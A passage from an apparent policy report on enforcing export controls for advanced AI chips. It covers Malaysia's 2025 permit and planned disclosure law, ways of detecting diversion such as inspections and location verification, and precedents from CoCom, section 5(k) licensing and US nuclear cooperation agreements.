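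The Malaysian Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets thresholds that closely follow the American ones, including a TPP of 4,800 and a performance density of 5.92. It covers chips that meet these thresholds, servers that contain them, and a band of weaker data centre chips. Anyone who plans to export these items, or to move them through Malaysia in transit or transshipment, must email a form to the ministry at least 30 days ahead. Applicants state the model and quantity, the route, the intended use, and the end user, including whether that user is a military body or has been sanctioned. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. The duty also applies in free industrial and commercial zones, which closes a route that smugglers often use.

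According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips*, an application for the permit must include a re-export licence from the chip's country of origin. This makes alignment easier to administer, because Malaysian officials can refuse a shipment that lacks an American licence without having to judge the Chinese buyer themselves. The requirement also adjusts automatically to changes in American policy. When BIS began in January 2026 to consider licences for H200s bound for China, a Malaysian exporter that obtained one could presumably satisfy this part of the Malaysian test as well. The drawback for Malaysia is that part of its trade policy now depends on decisions made in Washington.

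The permit has a weak legal foundation. Malaysia based it on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all for unlisted goods, instead of adding AI chips to its main list of strategic items. Under that section, exporters must give notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the item (w.media's *Malaysia imposes curbs on exports of US-origin AI chips* (2025)). According to the ministry's guideline, the aim is to control chips with potential uses in the military or in weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie thought it was unclear whether the ministry would closely scrutinise sales for other purposes, such as a Chinese technology company's AI products. A defendant could argue that such a sale falls outside section 12.

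Listing the chips would largely remove that argument. The ministry was reviewing the idea in July 2025, but Malaysia still described AI chips as unlisted goods when it notified the World Trade Organization of the measure a year later (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

A company that knowingly breaks the rule can be fined up to 20 million ringgit, about $4.9 million, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. For a scheme the size of the Singapore case, the maximum company fine would be less than 5 percent of the servers' value if a Malaysian court treated it as a single offence, or about $200 million if it treated each of the 41 transactions as a separate offence. The threat of prison may deter directors more than either fine, but it won't deter people who have already left the country.

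The permit also does not cover imports. Analysts at MIDF Research, quoted by TechNode Global, expected "zero impact" on data centres because importing chips for use in Malaysia does not trigger the rule. Leaving out imports reassured investors, but it also left the ministry with no record of the chips it expected to stay in the country.

### The planned disclosure law

Malaysia announced in November 2026 that it would fill this gap, but has not yet done so. Data centres would have to disclose their location, operators, largest cloud customers and electricity use, and how many AI chips they import, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The Digital Ministry expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian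 data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that the disclosure duty will apply only to chips under US export controls.

Knowing the largest customers will not always reveal the users. Many Malaysian data centres offer colocation, in which the operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. A tenant may then rent computing power to somebody else. Operators may know little about the final users, and confidentiality agreements bind most operators, according to Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post. A disclosure law would need to override those agreements and apply to tenants as well as operators. Such a law would only reveal remote access by Chinese companies, and Malaysia would need another rule to forbid it.

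### Ways of checking

To detect diversion, inspectors have to compare the chips that should be in a country with the chips that are there. The number they should find is

chips imported − chips exported with a permit − chips scrapped.

If a company imported 14,000 chips, exported 500 with permits and scrapped none, it should still have 13,500. If inspectors find 12,000, the company has to explain the other 1,500.

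**Reports on installed chips** supply the expected count. They cost little, and sellers already hold much of the information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) recounts that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and that most of the rest belonged to owners outside China. A government that could compel answers should be able to trace more chips than researchers using public sources. But a company that has smuggled its chips away will keep reporting them as installed, so someone has to check the reports.

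**Visits to end users** do this most directly, and they don't need to cover every chip. If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing, an inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random from the import records and asks to see those chips has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance. The inspector should read each number electronically from the chip, since anyone can print a label. The result holds only for that day, and weeks of notice give a dishonest company time to borrow equipment. American officers also need the host's consent to enter. A partner reluctant to admit them could send its own inspectors and let BIS choose the serial numbers.

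**Audits** cover purchase records, contracts and inventories, and private firms often conduct them. They can expose a buyer with no plausible use for its chips, and they intrude less on the partner's sovereignty than foreign officers do. But a determined insider can defeat them. US prosecutors allege that the three men charged in the Supermicro case fabricated documents and staged fake equipment to pass inventory audits. An auditor who only compared the equipment with the paperwork might have approved the inventory.

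Electricity data and satellite images offer a rough cross-check. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Power readings cannot establish how many chips a building contains. Tom's Hardware called doing so "virtually impossible", according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). If a site's electricity use falls by a tenth, it might have lost a tenth of its chips or just had a quiet month. The readings are more useful for catching a company that claims to have 10,000 working chips but draws almost no power.

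**Location checks** would ask each chip to show that it is still near its declared address. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds to come back can have come from no farther than

100 × *t* kilometres.

If a chip said to be in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method is less conclusive in a city like Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

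A smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in Johor respond in its place, so the key needs strong protection. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Inspectors would then have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit, and some visits would be to honest operators who had switched their chips off. The method cannot detect rental to a Chinese customer, because the chip stays where it should be.

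Location checking is closer to use than most other chip-based proposals. BIS listed signal timing as one way companies could verify location under the 2025 framework, and Nvidia disclosed in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for data centre operators. Optional software does little to stop a buyer who intends to smuggle chips. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips, and it obliged exporters to report chips that turned up in the wrong place.

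A partner might reasonably object to a foreign government holding a live map of its data centres. The partner could run the timing servers itself and report only failed checks, but the United States would then have to trust it to report them.

**Customer checks** for rented computing power would require data centres to verify who their customers are, who owns those customers and what they want the computing power for. Ansari considers this achievable in the near term and providers' billing and usage records usable already. In tests, software recognised AI training from patterns of power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, but the tests did not involve customers trying to disguise their work. A customer can also split its orders among several providers, so the partner government, or someone it appoints, would have to combine the providers' records.

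| Check | What it detects | Cost | What the partner must accept | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on installed chips | Gaps between imports and declared stock | Low | Commercial data passed to governments | Usable now; Malaysia's is still planned |
| Visits | Missing chips on the day of the visit | High per site | Foreign officers, or its own officers working from BIS's selection | In use |
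| Audits | False records and implausible purchases | Moderate, mostly for companies | Outside access to company books | In use, but insiders can deceive auditors |
| Location checks | Chips moved far from their declared site | Low per chip once the system exists | Continuous tracking of hardware on its soil | Software exists |
| Customer checks | Forbidden remote users | Moderate, mostly for data centres | Limits on customers' confidentiality | Partly in use; weak across several providers |
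| Metering on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | High during development | Monitoring built into foreign hardware | Still needs research |

Metering is too far off to support an agreement signed now. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four, so a programme begun in 2026 would probably not cover most chips before the early 2030s. For the next few years, the most practical combination is compulsory reports, random visits to test them, and location checks to help inspectors decide where to go.

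### From law to enforcement

Malaysia had adopted the American thresholds almost exactly, but on 1 December 2026, more than 16 months after its permit took effect, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A few weeks earlier, he had said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, and that the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against them.

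The United States is partly responsible for this failure. The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to report monthly on the shipments to US-owned data centres that it exempts from licensing, so Washington will soon hold some of the information Johari wants. Singapore also asked for American information in the Megaspeed case, and Wong said that "not all of it was forthcoming". CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost many experienced officials. An agreement that sets deadlines for the partner's replies should set the same deadlines for BIS.

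Several indicators could show whether a partner enforces its law, but the easiest to count are also the most ambiguous. A rise in prosecutions may mean better policing or more smuggling. A year without a refused permit may mean exporters obey the rule or ignore it. Comparing a partner's permitted exports with China's recorded imports is more informative, though not conclusive. The time a government takes to answer a request for information is easier to interpret, as is the share of imported chips it can match to a named owner and site.

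Random checks come closest to measuring diversion. Doubling a partner's allowance leaves the United States better off only if the partner cuts the rate of diversion by more than half, for example from 10 percent to below 5. To detect a fall from 10 percent to 5 with reasonable confidence, inspectors would need to look for about 435 randomly chosen chips before the agreement and another 435 afterwards. In practice they would need to look for more, because chips travel in servers and shipments and tend to go missing together. A small team could easily do this work, but it has to start before the extra chips arrive so that there is an earlier rate to compare. Inspectors also have to draw the sample from import records, since a data centre's own inventory may omit missing chips. Malaysia did not yet have those records in December 2026.

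## CoCom: how Cold War allies and neutral countries were brought in

The United States began seeking matching export controls from other governments at the start of the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 it worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in which Western governments agreed on what to keep from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. To get reluctant governments to cooperate, the United States also attached conditions to its aid, its export licences and some individual computers. The closest precedent for trading chips for export controls is the licence bargain it offered to countries outside CoCom in the 1980s.

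### An embargo without a treaty

CoCom started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17. The founders probably never put their agreement in writing. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that members had no legal obligation to take part in CoCom's discussions or follow its decisions.

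CoCom's informality suited European governments, which did not want the public to see them discriminating against the Soviet Union in trade, as the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in a podcast. The Reagan administration sought treaty status for it but gave up after West European delegates warned that their parliaments would not approve a treaty, according to a 1984 press report, *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*.

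The members kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers. They argued mostly about the industrial list. Any member could block adding an item to it, or block an exception, which was a one-off permission to sell a listed item to a particular buyer. Delegates met in Paris every week to consider requests. For less advanced goods, a government could approve the sale itself and report it to CoCom afterwards.

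The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had a reputation as the strictest member, yet it received 500 of the 1,035 exceptions granted in 1978, partly because American companies led the world in computers and so had more listed goods to sell. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, describes how other members responded to the American requests by seeking more exceptions themselves and sometimes ignoring CoCom altogether. Washington risks a similar reaction from its partners today by licensing H200s for China.

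### The Battle Act: aid as a lever

In CoCom's early years, the United States had great leverage over its allies because they needed its money. Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid in 1949, about 3.4 times the value of its total trade with Eastern Europe. In October 1951, the U.S. Congress (1951) made American aid conditional on export controls through the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act.

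The act required the United States to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let embargoed goods go to the Soviet bloc. The president could make no exception for arms or nuclear materials. For other goods, he could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, but had to explain the decision to six congressional committees. Congress also told the administration to negotiate controls on less important goods with aid recipients, and to invite countries that received no aid to cooperate.

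The United States never cut off aid under the act. In August 1953 the president continued aid to France, West Germany, Norway and Britain, although all four had allowed embargoed shipments. *East-West Trade Trends*, a 1954 report to Congress by the Foreign Operations Administration, which administered the act, put such shipments by all aid recipients at about $15 million over 1952 and 1953. That was roughly half of 1 percent of the non-communist world's exports to the Soviet bloc. Commitments made before the embargo lists took effect accounted for 74 percent of the $15 million, leaving only about $4 million in new breaches. These figures cover only shipments that governments knowingly permitted.

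The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether this meant that the threat had worked or that American officials had avoided using it. It did find that CoCom's exceptions made it easier to avoid carrying out the threat, because the president could cite CoCom's approval of a sale as a reason to continue aid. Allies may have feared publicity more than the loss of aid, because the State Department's reports to Congress listed the destination, product and value of each sale the president had excused.

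Changes in the embargo list offer some evidence of what the allies conceded. By one estimate, the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 in November 1951 and peaked at 285 in January 1952. Almost all of this growth came before the Battle Act could have had much effect, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, is a more likely cause. Congress had attached a similar condition to aid in an appropriation act earlier in 1951, so the threat was not entirely new. Between March and August 1954, with the Battle Act fully in force, members cut the list from 265 items to 170. Item counts are a crude measure because one entry may cover far more trade than another, but the threat of losing aid evidently did not stop the allies from getting a much shorter list after the war.

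Allies made practical concessions. Belgium required exporters of some goods to sign a pledge that the goods would not be re-exported, and those who broke it lost the right to further licences of that kind. From July 1952, American goods passing through Canada had to carry a copy of the US export declaration. But Belgium required no licence for most goods in transit, which left smugglers a route. Most of these governments had built their licensing systems for other reasons, such as conserving foreign currency, so the controls were only partly due to the Battle Act.

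The threat to end all aid was too severe to be credible. If France let a few machine tools through, the president could either cut off a major ally or do nothing, and doing nothing was the easy choice during the Cold War. A chip allowance is more flexible, because BIS could cut it by a tenth for a minor breach. American leverage also shrank as Europe recovered. By 1955 American aid had fallen to $2 billion, less than the $2.5 billion of trade between Western and Eastern Europe. CoCom lasted for almost another four decades, so members must have had other reasons to stay. They saw the Soviet Union as a threat, and for years they could buy many advanced products only from the United States.

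### Section 5(k): licences as a reward

Embargoed goods still leaked through countries that had never joined CoCom. As early as 1951, American chiefs of mission in Eastern Europe met in Paris and recommended getting outside countries to cooperate on strategic materials, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Switzerland and Sweden, the main alternative suppliers of some listed goods, cooperated informally and not always predictably. By the 1980s, newly industrialised countries such as South Korea and Singapore also mattered because they had begun to make controlled goods.

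In 1985 Congress amended section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act so that if a country outside CoCom agreed to restrictions comparable to CoCom's, American exporters could sell there on some of the terms that applied to CoCom members. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study, describes the main benefits, including a general licence that let exporters ship less sensitive goods without applying each time. Officials also had to decide on most applications within 15 working days, or 30 if they gave notice that they needed longer. If they missed the deadline, the exporter could ship as if it had a licence.

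That last provision would be valuable in a chip agreement because it would limit delays like those that G42 and Microsoft faced. If silence counts as approval, officials who want to withhold the chips have to say so. But the rule would put more pressure on an understaffed BIS, which might refuse applications to avoid missing the deadline.

CoCom described what it wanted from outside countries much more clearly than BIS did in 2025. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists five elements:

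- import certificates, by which the buyer's government took responsibility for preventing diversion, and documents confirming delivery;
- controls on the re-export of goods from CoCom countries;
- controls on the country's own exports of the same kinds of goods;
- cooperation with checks before a licence and after shipment;
- cooperation in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on goods in transit.

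This list covers much of what an aligned regime needs today, apart from customer checks for rented computing power.

Five countries had received benefits by the end of 1990, and South Korea had signed a memorandum but was still waiting for them. The National Academies considered only a few of the nine possible benefits valuable. These allowed freer re-export, bulk shipments of more advanced goods through approved distributors, or licence-free sales of a wider range of goods.

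| Country | First benefit | Benefits received (of nine) | Valuable benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 | All except a planned licence for trade within CoCom |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 | The same as Switzerland |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 | Re-export of less advanced goods to China |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 | None |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 | None |
| South Korea | Expected in late 1990 | 0 | None |

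Singapore got little for its cooperation. One of its two benefits covered sales to government agencies. The other, a general licence for less sensitive goods, was granted in October 1987 and lost most of its value in 1988, when Congress expanded a similar licence for the whole non-communist world, including countries with no agreement. A country that signs a chip agreement also risks losing its advantage if Washington later makes chips easier for everyone to buy, as it did in May 2025 when it abandoned the caps.

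Other CoCom members further reduced the value of the American offer because most of them rarely restricted sales to neutral or friendly countries, except for arms and goods that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. A Swedish company that found American licensing too slow could often buy from West Germany or Japan instead. Some members were also reluctant to negotiate with outside countries because they disliked the American insistence on controlling re-exports. CoCom as a whole offered no economic reward for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing.

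The United States had some penalties of its own. An early form of the foreign direct product rule fell mainly on industrial countries without comparable controls. The 1987 study lists six of them: Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. By the end of 1990, all except Taiwan had received benefits or signed a memorandum. From 1985 the Pentagon also reviewed some licence applications for 15 friendly destinations where it considered the risk of diversion particularly high. These governments may therefore have cooperated as much to escape American restrictions as to gain the benefits.

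Some countries had to change their export controls more than others. The 1987 study describes Austria, a neutral state, as enforcing whatever re-export conditions the country of origin had set, while restricting Austrian-made goods only to prevent shortages or price swings. This gave Washington the second of CoCom's five elements but not the third, control of the country's own products. Malaysia's permit is similar, since it relies on a re-export licence from the chip's country of origin, but the missing element would matter less there because Malaysia makes no advanced AI chips of its own. South Korea already avoided direct trade with communist countries, because it assumed that anything it sold them might reach North Korea. It therefore probably gave up less trade under its new promises than a country with customers in the Soviet bloc would have.

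Even so, South Korea took years to complete the bargain. It signed its memorandum in 1987, its parliament ratified the agreement in 1989, and it was due to receive its first benefits in late 1990. On that timetable, no government could have met BIS's requirements in the four months that the 2025 offer lasted.

American officials judged compliance by progress on the five elements, and released benefits in stages as a government put them into practice. A CoCom working group tracked this progress. The staged approach kept the United States from rewarding promises that had not been carried out, but a country could adopt all five elements and still let controlled goods be diverted, because none of the elements set a limit on diversion. Congress had also created a larger reward. The president could certify that a country's controls met certain legal standards, after which the United States could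 no longer require licences for most exports to it. By 1991 no president had certified any country, even within CoCom.

### Supercomputers

Washington treated supercomputers separately, excluding them even from the licence that let foreign government bodies buy almost any controlled item. In the 1980s nearly all supercomputers came from American and Japanese companies, so the two governments agreed to apply similar safeguards to their exports. This kept either country's companies from losing sales to the other's because of stricter conditions.

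In the late 1980s the United States, which did not fully trust India, allowed it to buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The model was less powerful than the one India had requested, and the sale came with safeguards meant to keep the machine out of nuclear and missile research. India did not have to align its export controls. The safeguards applied to one machine at one site, much as a validated end user approval applies to one company's data centres, so they did nothing about other goods passing through India. India also began building its own parallel supercomputers and unveiled the first in 1991, so restricting a friendly country can encourage it to develop the alternatives Washington wants to avoid.

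### Enforcement among allies: the pipeline and Toshiba

Each CoCom government enforced the rules on its own companies. In 1982 the United States tried to override its allies over a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. On 18 June President Reagan extended American sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. European governments told their companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts. Reagan withdrew it on 13 November, and the allies agreed to review East–West trade thoroughly. Canada, France and Britain have also passed laws to shield their companies from such American controls. The episode suggests that Washington has limited power to impose controls on a partner whose own companies make the goods.

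In the worst known breach of CoCom's rules, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled milling machines for ship propellers between 1982 and 1984. A Leningrad shipyard used the technology to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. The case became a scandal in 1987.

Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment. The French government defended the sales by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". The Norwegian police investigation later exposed sales by the French toolmaker Forest-Liné, and police arrested four of its executives. One government's failure to enforce the rules had given companies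 elsewhere a reason to break them. An agreement with Malaysia could weaken in the same way if Malaysian traders saw competitors in Thailand moving the same chips to China unpunished.

Japan punished Toshiba Machine lightly. A court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences, while the trade ministry barred it from exporting to communist countries for a year. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. In 1988 Congress imposed a harsher penalty, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. The American market was worth far more to Toshiba than the Soviet contract, so the threat of losing it was probably a stronger deterrent than Japan's fine.

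The Foreign Service Journal (2025) rejects a widely repeated estimate of $30 billion in damage because that figure rested largely on the exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

The scandal led CoCom to set up a working group in January 1988 on a "common standard" of enforcement. The group defined the elements of an effective licensing and enforcement system and asked each member to assess itself against them. In June 1990 members agreed to comply fully with the standard by April 1991. They wanted equally effective controls rather than identical ones. This respected differences in national law but made weaknesses hard to prove, and the National Academies called judgements of effectiveness subjective.

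As a reward for the reforms, members were also negotiating licence-free trade with one another, and the United States wanted to exclude certain sensitive goods until every member had met the common standard. This followed the National Academies' 1987 study, *Balancing the National Interest*, which recommended a shared "wall" of controls around the West and much freer trade inside it. It argued that this area should eventually include advanced countries outside CoCom.

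CoCom had little time to test the new standard. In June 1990 members agreed to replace the industrial list with a shorter core list and to ease controls on Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. They also planned to extend broad special treatment to countries that posed less of a threat and had adopted safeguards for the technology they imported. CoCom was now offering the old bargain to some of the countries it had been created to restrict. The Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, and members disbanded CoCom on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser successor, followed in 1996.

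### Whether the embargo worked

The evidence on CoCom's effectiveness is mixed. Philip Hanson, a leading scholar of Soviet trade, concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* goes further, arguing that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory but that the same methods would probably not work as well now.

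There is also plenty of evidence of leaks. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired came through its intelligence services. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures do not fit well with Mountain's, perhaps because the lead varied by technology. They also come from officials who had reasons to defend the controls or ask for stronger ones.

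Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union's own economy held it back more than CoCom did. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by adopting unfamiliar equipment, so stolen technology often spread slowly. China's companies are far better at absorbing the technology they obtain, so on this view a leak of the same size would do more damage today.

That argument is weaker for AI chips than for designs or machine tools. A Chinese company that obtains an H100 can use it immediately, but it cannot make another. It needs a continuing supply, so controls that reduce smuggling still limit China's computing power, even if some chips get through. Chinese engineers may learn something from those chips, but China's factories would still lack the most advanced production equipment.

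None of these estimates separates the effect of a partner's controls from that of American controls, so nobody can say how much diversion Austria or Singapore prevented in return for its licences.

### Cold War conditions and AI chips

CoCom's members belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union, and repeated crises renewed their fear of invasion. They still disagreed with Washington about how much trade to give up. The partners that matter most for chip diversion have no such alliance against China. Malaysia and Indonesia may dislike smuggling because it damages their reputations or provokes Washington, but these are weaker reasons to turn away customers than CoCom's members had.

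US partners today also have more trade to lose than CoCom members did. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. A government considering a chip agreement must therefore weigh higher costs from lost business and possible retaliation against whatever Washington offers. Washington had more leverage under the Battle Act, since American aid to Western Europe in 1951 was worth about 1.6 times the region's trade with the East.

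The United States has a stronger position in the supply of AI chips than it had in most CoCom goods. In 1987 a neutral country could often buy from another Western supplier on easier terms. Today, a government that wants large numbers of the best AI chips has to buy American designs, and Huawei can spare few of its own chips. A larger chip allowance could therefore be a much better reward than most of the section 5(k) benefits, if Washington doesn't give the same access to countries that refuse to sign.

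Malaysia also differs from the partners that caused CoCom the most trouble. French and Japanese companies made goods that competed with American ones, so each government feared that restricting exports would hand sales to another country's companies. Malaysian companies instead resell and rent out chips that American companies design. The fear of losing sales to foreign competitors persists mainly in chipmaking equipment, where Japanese and Dutch companies have their own sales to protect. Lind and Mastanduno's pessimism about allied cooperation is based largely on such suppliers, and it applies less well to a country that chips merely pass through.

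CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, an advantage that separate agreements lack. The United States announced its recent chipmaking controls before its partners announced theirs, and Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the meantime. If Malaysia and Thailand sign agreements a year apart, smugglers will similarly have that year to change routes.

Two American export control specialists, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, have proposed a successor to CoCom that would coordinate controls on China, Russia and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal organisation would force governments to choose sides in public, and some, perhaps including South Korea, would decline. The section 5(k) agreements offer a way to avoid that choice. Finland, a neutral country with a long Soviet border, obtained eight of the nine licensing benefits without joining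 CoCom.

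## Nuclear supply agreements and the regimes that decide by consensus

The United States has traded supply for controls longest in civil nuclear energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, other countries can buy American reactors and fuel only if they accept limits on how they use them. These limits go much further than the promises Washington obtained in the 1980s in exchange for easier licences, but successive administrations have relaxed them for countries they particularly wanted as partners.

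### What a Section 123 agreement requires

Section 123 of the act sets the terms, so officials call the result a 123 agreement. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, list nine conditions that an agreement must normally meet. In the wording of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, the most important are:

- safeguards (accounting and inspections to detect diversion to weapons) on everything supplied, for as long as the buyer has it, even if the agreement ends;
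- for countries without nuclear weapons, safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it;
- no military or explosive use;
- no transfer to anyone else without American consent;
- no enrichment or reprocessing of the material without American consent.

Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Both processes can produce material for reactor fuel or for the core of a bomb.

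The conditions also cover material that the buyer produces with American equipment. The buyer needs American consent to reprocess plutonium that forms in an American-supplied reactor, even if the uranium came from another country. A chip agreement with an equivalent clause would cover the models that customers train on exported chips. Malaysia's permit has no such clause, so it would not have stopped the Chinese engineers who reportedly planned in 2025 to train models there and take them back to China.

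A 123 agreement makes a country eligible to buy but does not guarantee it any exports. American companies still need a licence for each export, usually from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States can demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied. The United States must also stop exports to a country that materially violates the agreement or helps another country acquire nuclear weapons. The president can waive the cut-off, as presidents could under the Battle Act, but Congress can block the waiver by passing a resolution within 60 days of continuous session.

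The right of return is partly symbolic, because a reactor that has run for ten years is hard to ship home. A buyer has more reason to fear losing its fuel supply than having to return the reactor. Chips are easy to ship, but after a few years they would be worth much less to either side.

Congress made it easier for a president to insist on the nine conditions than to drop them. A standard agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a law against it, but an agreement that exempts a country from any condition needs a law approving it. A statute on chip agreements could copy this rule, so that a deal meeting minimum export control standards took effect by default and a weaker one needed Congress's approval. In 2025, BIS alone could decide whether a partner's assurances were good enough for a higher cap.

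### The Emirati terms, and a neighbour's easier ones

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms in any American nuclear agreement. In 2009 it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, regardless of who supplied the equipment. The United States would not license any exports until the UAE brought into force the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. The UAE did so in December 2010, a year after the agreement took effect.

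An earlier draft of the agreement let the United States end cooperation and ask for its material back only if the UAE exploded a nuclear bomb, Inside U.S. Trade reported. After critics called that too weak, the two governments added a right to terminate the agreement if the UAE began enriching uranium.

The UAE gave up little that it had or wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, it had no nuclear material under safeguards and had announced in 2008 that it would rely on imported fuel. But a government can abandon a policy more easily than a treaty obligation, and President Obama's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), presented this change from policy to legal duty as the main gain. A chip agreement with a government that already has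 good controls could likewise be worth signing if it made those controls harder to repeal, though that would justify a smaller reward than new controls would.

The agreement also lets the UAE receive as much enriched uranium as the two governments agree its reactors need. In setting that amount, they must take into account that the UAE has given up making its own. The United States promised to "endeavor" to supply the fuel on time. A chip allowance set this way would grow with a partner's needs, unlike the fixed caps of 2025. But the need for chips is harder to determine than the need for reactor fuel, which engineers can calculate, because a data centre company can nearly always find a use for more chips.

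The UAE's own export controls, which were not a condition of the nuclear agreement, improved more slowly. American officials had long worried that traders in Dubai and elsewhere were sending sensitive goods to Iran. In February 2007 the Commerce Department proposed licence requirements for countries with a high risk of diversion, a plan widely thought to be aimed at the UAE. The UAE adopted a stronger export control law that August, but by July 2010 it had not issued regulations to implement the law or fully staffed the office responsible for it.

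Emirati officials acted against smuggling before the regulations were in place. The ambassador listed six interdictions of Iran-bound ships in about three months of 2008, some carried out jointly with the United States. Still, the UAE left its export control law incomplete for three years, whereas it brought the Additional Protocol into force within a year, when American exports depended on it. Writing regulations and hiring staff may be harder than ratifying a protocol, but the difference in speed supports releasing chips in stages.

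Some members of Congress wanted to delay the nuclear agreement until the UAE improved its export controls. They introduced a bill that would have required the president to certify progress first, but the agreement took effect without that certification.

American officials hoped that the Emirati terms would become a model, and a State Department spokesman called them the "gold standard". By December 2013, the Obama administration had decided not to demand them of every country. In its 2014 agreement, Vietnam stated only an intent to buy its fuel on the international market.

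In July 2026, the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia on easier terms than it had given the UAE. The agreement could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium after a feasibility study, and does not require it to adopt the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement instead, but the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) points out that the extra inspections cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. The safeguards agreement is therefore closer to a validated end user approval for chips than to aligned national controls.

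Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the Saudi agreements as meeting "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies objected in AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement that could pave way* (2026) that Washington was willing to transfer highly sensitive technology without the usual oversight. Competition partly explains Washington's willingness. Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, and the reactor contracts are worth tens of billions of dollars.

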